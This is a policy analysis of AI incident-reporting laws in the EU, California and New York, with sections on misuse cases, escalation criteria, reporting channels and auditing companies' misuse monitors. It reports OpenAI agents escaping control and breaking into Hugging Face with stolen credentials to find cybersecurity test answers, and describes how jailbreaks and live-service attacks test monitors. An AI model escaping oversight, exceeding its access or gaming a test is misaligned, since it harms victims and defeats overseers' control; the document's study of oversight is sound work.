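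**California.** SB 53 would apply only if the attackers used a model above the computation threshold. They used Claude, and Anthropic says the cyber cases in its report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Even if at least one of these was a frontier model, the campaign would still have to match one of the four kinds of incident.

- *Access to the weights:* the attackers stole customers' API keys, which let them use the model but not copy it. Nobody was injured either.
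- *A catastrophic risk that materialised:* the attackers were not building a weapon, and the model did not escape their control. That leaves an attack without meaningful human oversight, but people chose the targets.
- *Loss of control:* the model did what its users wanted.
- *Deception of the developer:* criminals may have disguised their purpose, but there is no sign that the model itself deceived Anthropic.

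The loss would also have to exceed $1 billion in a single incident, so the state probably could not add together losses from break-ins at unrelated companies. If thieves took five million card records from one company, the average loss would have to be more than $200 per record. SB 53 counts intangible property, which may include data, but the cost of replacing cards or notifying customers is less clearly a loss of property. California therefore probably would not have required Anthropic to report the campaign.

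The answer would be the same under New York's RAISE Act if it had been in force, because its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

The rows vary the facts to show which ones matter. In every row, the model is above the threshold in all three places, and misuse counts as an incident in the EU.

| Invented facts | EU | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
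| The campaign as published | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
| People direct the attack; a hospital's systems fail and one patient dies | Reportable | Not reportable |
| People direct the attack; one company loses $1.2 billion in property | Reportable | Not reportable |
| AI attacks without meaningful oversight; one company loses $50 million in property | Reportable | Not reportable |
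| AI attacks without meaningful oversight; one company loses $1.2 billion in property | Reportable | Reportable |
| People use the model's expert help to make a biological weapon that kills 60 | Reportable | Reportable |

In the EU, a single death can be enough to require a report. In the two states, a death alone must be reported only if it results from unauthorised access to the weights or from loss of control. A cyberattack by criminals must be reported only if the loss is enormous and human oversight is absent. The rule on weapons in the last row applies whether or not a human directs the model, because it concerns the help that the model gives.

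The test of human oversight could become hard to apply. According to Anthropic, attackers often give the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen credential, and may not understand the systems it breaks into. A developer could argue that choosing the target is meaningful oversight, while the state could reply that someone who doesn't understand an attack can't supervise it. The test also treats equally harmful attacks differently. If two attacks each cause a loss of $1.2 billion, the developer has to report the one that the criminal left to the AI but not the one that the criminal managed closely.

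Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted authorities and victims anyway. American law left that decision to the company.

### How 2026 tested California's law

The first major test of SB 53 was a break-in by AI agents rather than human misuse. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

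According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's incident categories clearly do not apply, since nobody was hurt and no reported loss came near $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest match because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls. But bypassing a control is not necessarily deception, and the developer would also have to find that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

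On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under other laws: California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not monitor its experiments closely enough and misled the public about their safety. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted more than 80 to investigators.

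The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline. But a lawsuit four months after the break-in is a poor substitute for an early report, which could warn other companies while the danger lasts.

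OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

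By then OpenAI had asked for a stricter law. In August it urged California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Its proposal would help with cases like Hugging Face but would do little about criminals who use a finished model, because it concerns monitoring during development.

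### Wider or narrower triggers

SB 53 was narrower than its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had first wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required reports within 72 hours and annual outside audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The legislature then narrowed SB 53 as well, limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis of the amendments. After the Hugging Face break-in, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

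There is a strong case for widening the reporting triggers for misuse. Governments need to learn about serious attacks before there are 50 victims, and a provider may be the only party that can connect break-ins at a dozen companies. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that neither has a mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report. Neither law requires reports of near misses. The ShinyHunters campaign illustrates the first gap, since its scale is apparent only when someone considers the break-ins together.

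Singer and colleagues also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, but they warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers decide on stricter measures. This is a reasonable defence of a cautious first law, but almost nothing meets the law's trigger for reporting, so it will not produce much evidence.

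Cost is another argument for narrow reporting triggers. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. A stricter law could therefore protect OpenAI, which asked for it, from competition. This objection applies more to OpenAI's proposed security requirements than to a duty to send a short report about a case the provider has already investigated.

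The volume of reports is a more serious problem. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 average nearly 7,900 a day. If every ban required a report, the authority could not read them all, and the provider would have to send the state personal information about many people who had done little or nothing wrong.

A narrower trigger for misuse could avoid this. A developer might have to report when it has confirmed that somebody used its model to break into an identifiable organisation, or to prepare an attack likely to kill or seriously injure people. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse amount to about 16 a week. Many of those users were only preparing attacks, so fewer would meet the first condition. However, Anthropic also banned accounts that the study did not include. An authority with trained staff could handle even several times 16 reports a week. This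 rule would have covered the ShinyHunters campaign without requiring anyone to calculate a billion-dollar loss or decide how closely the criminals were supervising the AI.

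## What happens to an incident report

In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. A report can prevent further harm only if someone there reads it in time and passes the relevant parts to people who can act on them.

### From receipt to publication

Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The text of SB 53 on the legal website Counsel Stack requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES may ask for more and probably needs to, because none of these items shows whether an attack is still going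 on or who else is in danger.

The next step is triage, or sorting reports by urgency. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the law sets no deadline or order of priority for these reviews. In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues listed triage among the design choices California still faced.

A less severe incident can be more urgent. Suppose two reports arrive on the same morning. In the first, criminals used a model's expert help to make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, and the police have already arrested the whole group. In the second, thieves copied a model's weights, injured a guard and escaped. The first incident did far more harm, but the second is more urgent because the thieves may be about to use or sell the model.

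Cal OES will often have further questions about a report, but SB 53's reporting section gives it no express power to demand answers. New York's new office will be able to demand them. In California, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Cal OES or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients doesn't include victims, local police or other AI companies. If a report revealed that a gang was using several companies' models against hospitals, the warning to the hospitals might have to come from a state or federal agency. Cal OES could perhaps send a general warning itself. The reporting portal is on the page of its Cybersecurity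 Integration Center. The center's legal tasks, also listed on Counsel Stack, include coordinating information sharing with local agencies, utilities and other service providers.

The public will learn much less. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. Copies sent to legislators and the governor may also be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

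Anonymity will be hard to achieve with so few developers. If the first yearly report described a single incident in which AI agents broke into another company's platform, anyone who had followed the news would think of OpenAI. Cal OES could prevent this by removing details, but other companies need those details to protect themselves.

A yearly report is also slow, and Cal OES has published other reports very late. Its report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out about seven years after the fire, based on the timing a state legislator gave LAist. Cal OES told LAist that it was committed to streamlining its processes while upholding rigorous standards. The AI report at least has a fixed date, and a summary of a few incidents should be much easier to write than an account of a major fire.

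### What is known about the reports so far

Cal OES does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to a state list of reports owed to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story, reports that companies disclosed dozens of cases in 2026 in which they lost control of AI agents. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether the law required companies to report any of them to Cal OES. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require companies to disclose such incidents and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to one death or serious injury, which would leave Cal OES with far more reports to sort.

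The first yearly count of misuse by people could easily be zero, because the law's triggers exclude nearly all known cases. A zero could mean that no catastrophe happened, that serious misuse fell below the threshold, or that a company failed to report. A failure to report is a realistic possibility, since reporting is not yet routine in the industry. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the policy report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly carried out incident reports. He also expects the law's effect to depend heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it.

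### Ten incidents and eight criteria

An agency that receives many reports needs criteria for deciding which ones to escalate, meaning pass upwards for a wider response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of such criteria and applied it to real incidents. They started with 27 considerations from AI rules and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria:

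1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the scope of the rules?
3. Is it of a kind that needs escalation even before anyone is hurt, such as help with a biological weapon or theft of a model's weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 on a five-level scale?
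6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The researchers chose ten incidents to cover the four high-risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control) and some newer problems, such as failures involving several AI agents. For each incident, they asked which criterion would have led to escalation and what evidence at the time would have supported it. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

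Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", which in this study means that countries need to coordinate. Two were classified as "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, and three as "discard". The table shows six of the ten.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked spies used Claude to attack critical infrastructure | Escalate | Met an immediate trigger |
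| Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people | Escalate | Serious when assessors grouped the cases |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Related campaigns, spread across borders, irreversible harm |
| A platform for AI agents left its database open | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
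| OpenAI did not warn the police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause the shooting |

The last row is the Tumbler Ridge case. "Discard" means only that no international response was needed, so the result doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

The criteria worked well for single, severe events such as the espionage campaign, but the severity scale was poorly suited to harm that builds up from many small cases. Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak, but a single image might score only 2 or 3. The incident reached "escalate" because criterion 4 let the assessors consider the images together. Even then, no single category of harm reached level 4 on the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. The causation test was also hard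 to apply, because nobody could establish for each image whether the harm would have happened without AI.

Gomez and colleagues use these cases and a comparison with existing laws to identify four reasons why the EU AI Act and SB 53 are likely to miss serious incidents.

Most reporting triggers in the two laws require harm that has already happened. A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon but cannot see what the user does next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report every case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak.

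The laws also treat each incident separately. By contrast, DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to add together incidents with the same root cause.

Some thresholds, such as the breach of a "fundamental rights" obligation, are hard to apply because a developer's engineers cannot easily tell from a log whether they have been met. California's numerical thresholds are clear but miss moderate incidents. DORA again takes a middle course, with several measurable tests, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a loss of more than €100,000.

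Finally, some harm has no clear beginning or end. The study's main example is psychological harm to chatbot users, but steady low-level fraud is similar. Financial firms handle fraud by comparing losses with a normal level and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose AI-assisted romance scams usually cost a bank's customers about €200,000 a month. A rule could require a report whenever losses stayed above €300,000 for two months, even if no single scam was large. AI developers cannot apply such a rule yet because they lack common categories of harm and enough data to know what is normal.

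The study explains how serious incidents could be missed, but it can't show how often they are, because its ten incidents were chosen for variety. Other assessors might also have scored them differently, and the researchers tested their own criteria rather than the exact wording of the laws. They argue for mandatory reporting because developers are usually the first to see the danger and have the least reason to report it, while the people who could measure the harm don't know what the developer saw. That argument doesn't depend on how often incidents are missed.

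### Reports from people outside the company

Automated monitors miss many problems that people notice. In generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest, according to a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The study covered "production incidents", which are failures in live cloud services, such as outages or slow responses, so the figure mainly reflects reliability problems and may not hold for misuse. A customer notices an outage immediately, but a fraud victim may never learn that AI was involved, so victims probably report a smaller share of misuse. Monitors may also find a smaller share, because offenders try to avoid them.

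Researchers, victims and other outsiders can report what they notice in several places. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that anyone can add to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. It has also published a common reporting framework, intended as a global benchmark for what a report should contain. MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, takes reports through ATLAS, its scheme for threats to AI systems. The figures below come from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 12 channels and proposes the system in the last row.

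| Channel | What it accepts | Who reads it | Fields (required / total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | Its editors, then the public | 7 / 19 |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | The OECD, then the public | 7 / 29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | MITRE and organisations it shares with | 15 / 53 |
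| CISA | Security incidents in any system | The agency and organisations it shares with | 18–20 / 28–45 |
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | 5 / 9–20 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident | Recipients the reporter chooses | 6 / 17–30 |

A hazard or vulnerability is a condition that could lead to an incident. "Flaw" is a broader term that includes anything that lets a system break a safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm.

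Whether misuse counts as an incident depends on the definition. The OECD includes harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so a crime committed with a working model can clearly qualify, but it is unclear whether it would under the EU AI Act. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm.

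A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models has to report it four times. Each company has its own form and categories, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors. Many of the researchers they consulted didn't know that some of the reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 channels let reporters remain anonymous, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence.

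FLARE-AI would replace the four forms with one. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. The reporter can then download the finished report or have the system send it to chosen developers, databases and security agencies in a format their software can read.

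The form also asks for information that recipients need for triage. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name. The means of access matters because a jailbreak that works in one coding tool may fail on the provider's own website.

FLARE-AI's design draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found. The team hasn't yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for attackers. It isn't designed to meet legal reporting duties, so a company that must report to the EU's AI Office would still have to do so separately.

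### How the press shapes public databases

The OECD's monitor depends on news coverage, and the AI Incident Database mostly contains incidents that the media have reported. If a bank quietly repays a defrauded customer, the fraud will probably appear in neither.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to measure this bias. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, and had none in more than half of the months.

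The two series also rose and fell at different times. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, so one series statistically explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the mismatch comes from differences in coverage. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving cars with a human supervisor, while the state also counts minor collisions that no newspaper would report. But the database would have misled anyone using it to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous. The number of incidents also depends on how many miles the cars drive, which the database doesn't record.

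The problem is probably worse for misuse, because there is no mandatory count to compare with. The espionage campaign in the escalation study has an entry in the AI Incident Database, but the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A company that publishes detailed threat reports may therefore seem to have more misuse than one that publishes nothing.

Databases can influence the press in turn. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. If other outlets repeat such a story, the extra coverage can bring more cases into the database. Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts interpret incident counts alongside knowledge of how people use the technology,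 as public-health officials do with incomplete disease figures.

### Near misses, secrecy and penalties

Aviation authorities investigate near misses as well as crashes, under international rules meant to find causes rather than assign blame. AI has no widely used equivalent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

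A duty to report near misses would have to define them narrowly. If every blocked request counted, one large provider could send thousands of reports a day, nearly all of them false alarms. Gomez and colleagues' eighth criterion, whether the event revealed a weakness that other systems share, is more practical. In the stolen-key example, the blocked attempt on Clinic Y would not qualify by itself, because the monitor worked. If the provider found that the thief had earlier got past the monitor with a jailbreak that also worked on other companies' models, that would be worth reporting even if nobody had been harmed.

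Companies are more likely to report incidents if doing so doesn't hurt them too much. American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which punishes violations, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional one if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme has collected well over a million reports.

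California doesn't separate incident reporting from enforcement for AI. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, may also forward the reports, and the law's reporting section doesn't prevent the state from using a report against the developer that sent it. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the description of an incident as short as the law allows.

A company may also hide an incident because it is already under investigation. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. The threat of punishment for the breach probably encouraged the concealment, but if concealment carried no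 penalty, other companies would have even more reason to hide breaches.

California's collision reports suggest that mandatory reporting with penalties can get companies to report regularly, even about minor events. But a collision on a public road usually has witnesses, so a company that hid one would risk exposure. Evidence of misuse may exist only in the provider's logs, so an authority would find it much harder to detect a missing report. Voluntary disclosure can also be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI admitted far more loss-of-control cases to investigators than it had disclosed publicly.

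A sensible rule would punish silence and false statements severely and treat a prompt, honest report leniently. Leniency should cover only the state's penalties, because victims would otherwise lose the right to compensation whenever a company reported its mistake.

Confidentiality rules could similarly limit what the agency publishes and when. Publishing a new jailbreak before providers have fixed it would help criminals, and naming a victim too early could disrupt a police investigation. Neither reason justifies withholding a general warning for a year. Within days, an agency could tell hospitals which signs of an attack to look for without naming the developer or the first victim. It could publish a fuller account, including the company's name, once the flaw is fixed and any investigation is over. The company might lose some business, but its customers could judge how well it had responded,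 and researchers could check whether the agency had acted on the report.

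## Auditing safeguards after release

Most figures on how well monitors catch misuse come from the companies that run them. In an outside audit, someone outside the company checks those figures and whether anyone acts on the flags. In the stolen-key example, the provider could truthfully report that its monitor blocked the attempt on Clinic Y. An auditor would also ask why the login to Shop X went through with a score of 0.81, who looked at the account the next morning, and when the software firm was notified.

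Tests before release can't show whether safeguards will keep working afterward. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if the model stays the same, a company may later loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Companies also run many models and versions at once, so an auditor who examines only the best-known product may miss a riskier one.

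According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access any customer has. Few of them examined the safeguards around a model or how a company makes decisions, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

### Attacking the live service

An auditor who wants to attack the live service needs a list of every route to the model (such as the website, the API, the coding tool and cloud resellers), the monitor's current settings on each route, and a record of recent changes. Testers then open ordinary accounts and try to get help that the company's rules forbid. They repeat this after each important change, reusing some attacks so that the results are comparable and adding some new ones.

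The result is a success rate for each route and the hours of work each success took. The testers can also record how long the provider took to notice them and close their accounts, which a laboratory test would not show.

Test results will be misleading if the provider knows which accounts belong to the testers. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so a recognised tester might face stricter monitoring than a new criminal would. Old attacks are also no longer useful as tests once the provider has trained its classifiers on them. Results depend heavily on the testers' skill, so if they find nothing, they may not have been good enough. The auditor should also confirm that the model under test is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the two.

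### Planting known cases

Attack tests show whether skilled people can get past the safeguards, but they don't measure what share of more ordinary misuse the provider catches. To measure that share, an auditor can plant cases for which the right response is already clear and trace each one through the provider's records.

| Step | Cases | Share of all planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor plants the case | 200 | 100% |
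| Monitor flags it | 170 | 85% |
| Reviewer opens it within the company's deadline | 140 | 70% |
| Provider takes the right action | 120 | 60% |

The monitor flags 85% of the cases, but the process as a whole handles only 60% of all cases properly. A test of the monitor alone would not have shown that staff handled 50 of the flagged cases late or wrongly.

With 200 cases, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a broken monitor but not a slight decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the monitor's catch rate from 85% to 82%, the auditor would need about 2,400 cases in each round.

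An auditor can test a company's monitoring by planting fake cases of misuse. The reviewers must not know which cases are fake, but someone at the company must, or the staff might report a fictitious terrorist to the police. The auditor should also plant harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

This method covers only the misuse the auditor thought of. An auditor who had never heard of the fake dating apps would probably not have planted anything like them. Planted accounts also tend to be new, so they are a poor test of a system that looks for changes in an established customer's behaviour.

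### Sampling past decisions

An auditor can also check how the company handled real cases. The auditor draws a random sample from the full list of closed cases and asks for the text, scores, reviewers' notes and times for each one. A second reviewer then judges each case without knowing what the company decided. The sample should include dismissed flags as well as bans, because appeals can reveal wrongful bans but not wrongly dismissed flags.

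If the second reviewer disagrees with the company in 15 of 100 cases, some of those 15 may be the auditor's mistakes, so the two sides need to discuss them before the auditor publishes an error rate. Hindsight is a particular problem because anyone who knows what happened in Tumbler Ridge will find the warning signs in that account more obvious than they were in June 2025. The auditor should therefore mix such cases with others and hide the outcomes.

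A company that prepares its own list of cases could leave out embarrassing ones. A hash chain would reveal later deletions, but not cases the company never recorded.

Short retention periods also limit what an auditor can examine. If a company deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days, an auditor who visits every December can't read anything from the spring. Drawing a small sample every month would solve this, although the company would have to keep that sample for longer.

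### How many exchanges an auditor would have to read

To look for misuse that the monitor missed, an auditor has to read exchanges that it did not flag. Suppose a share p of these are misuse. The chance that n randomly chosen exchanges contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the auditor would have a 5% chance of finding nothing in n tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

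The table applies this to a service with 10 million exchanges a day, assuming the auditor finds no misuse and takes one minute per exchange.

| Exchanges read | Upper bound on the misuse rate | Missed misuse per day could still be as high as | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 500,000 hours |

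If an auditor reads 3,000 exchanges and finds no missed misuse, the monitor could still be missing 10,000 cases a day. In the earlier example of rare and very serious misuse, the monitor missed one harmful exchange a day. To show that it missed no more than that, the auditor would have to read three full days of traffic, which would take 250 people about a year. A language model could read it much faster, but might miss the same cases as the monitor.

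The formula also assumes that the reader recognises misuse every time. If the reader recognises only half of it, the bound doubles to about 6/n. For the dating apps, reading single messages would not have revealed the misuse, however many were sampled, because each one looked innocent. The auditor would do better to sample accounts and read many exchanges from each, in which case n is the number of accounts.

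Auditors can read far fewer exchanges if they target their samples. Suppose that 100,000 of the day's exchanges scored just below the blocking threshold, and that 50 of them are misuse. An auditor who reads 3,000 of those 100,000 has about a 78% chance of finding at least one case. If the 3,000 were drawn from the whole service instead, the chance of finding any of those 50 would be about 1.5%.

A clean result from a targeted sample applies only to the group of exchanges the sample was drawn from. A jailbreak that fools the classifier may get a very low score, so an auditor who samples only exchanges just below the threshold would miss it. Auditors can also follow leads that don't depend on the classifier, such as victims' complaints or network addresses from another company's threat report.

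### Checking a company against its published framework

Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and reduce serious risks. An auditor can test whether a developer keeps each promise in its framework. If the developer promises that a reviewer will examine every high-severity flag within 24 hours, the auditor can compare the time of each flag with the time of its review. To check other promises, the auditor needs internal documents, such as release checklists and records of cases that staff escalated, as well as interviews about what happens in practice. The auditor then lists each deviation with the company's explanation for it.

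A company can pass an audit against its own policies by promising very little. An audit of OpenAI in autumn 2025 might have found that the company was following its rule on when to contact the police, but OpenAI replaced that rule after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also judge companies against regulations and industry best practices.

They also propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit deserves, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, mostly testing it from outside and reading a limited set of internal documents. At the second, they spend at least several months, examine records of decisions, interview staff across the company and repeat some of its internal tests. The third involves several years of oversight, and the fourth is meant to rule out deliberate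 deception by the company. Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. In January 2026 they judged the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The difference between the first and second levels matters for misuse because auditors at the first level could attack the live service, but would probably not examine enough records to judge how staff handled past cases.

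### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

As of December 2026, no EU or US law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor to review their misuse monitoring, though several rules and commitments come close.

| Source of the rule | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions | Applies to companies that signed it |
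| California, SB 53 | None | In force without an audit duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | None; amendments removed an annual audit | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Annual independent audit | Audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | External auditor | Voluntary; companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 |

Companies that sign the EU Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if a model is about as safe as one that has already been through this process, or if they can't find suitable evaluators. After release, they also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards. These commitments don't give outsiders access to the company's logs or enforcement decisions. The AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems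 doesn't provide that access either, since the provider does the monitoring itself.

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of any third-party evaluators in the reports they publish with new models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer that used none can say so. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 went further, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted report and send it to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed the audit requirement.

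A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) sent to committee in July would restore a yearly outside review. The reviewer would also report where a company's framework is too vague to check and whether the company's public statements contradict the findings. This would make it harder for a company to pass the review by promising very little.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires the auditor to check whether a large frontier developer complies with the rules on its safety framework and public reports, and to assess the company's internal controls in detail. But the framework covers only catastrophic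 risks, which the law defines almost exactly as California does. An auditor could therefore examine the monitor for biological weapons but not the one for fraud.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a part on independent verification. The White House has meanwhile relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

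The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but did not agree on when the auditor must finish. Their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors would check them against.

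Some outside reviews have already taken place. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level they define. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. These reviews mostly concern how models behave, so they provide little evidence about how well either company handles misuse by customers.

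### Who pays the auditor

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or limit the audit so narrowly that it misses the main risks. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

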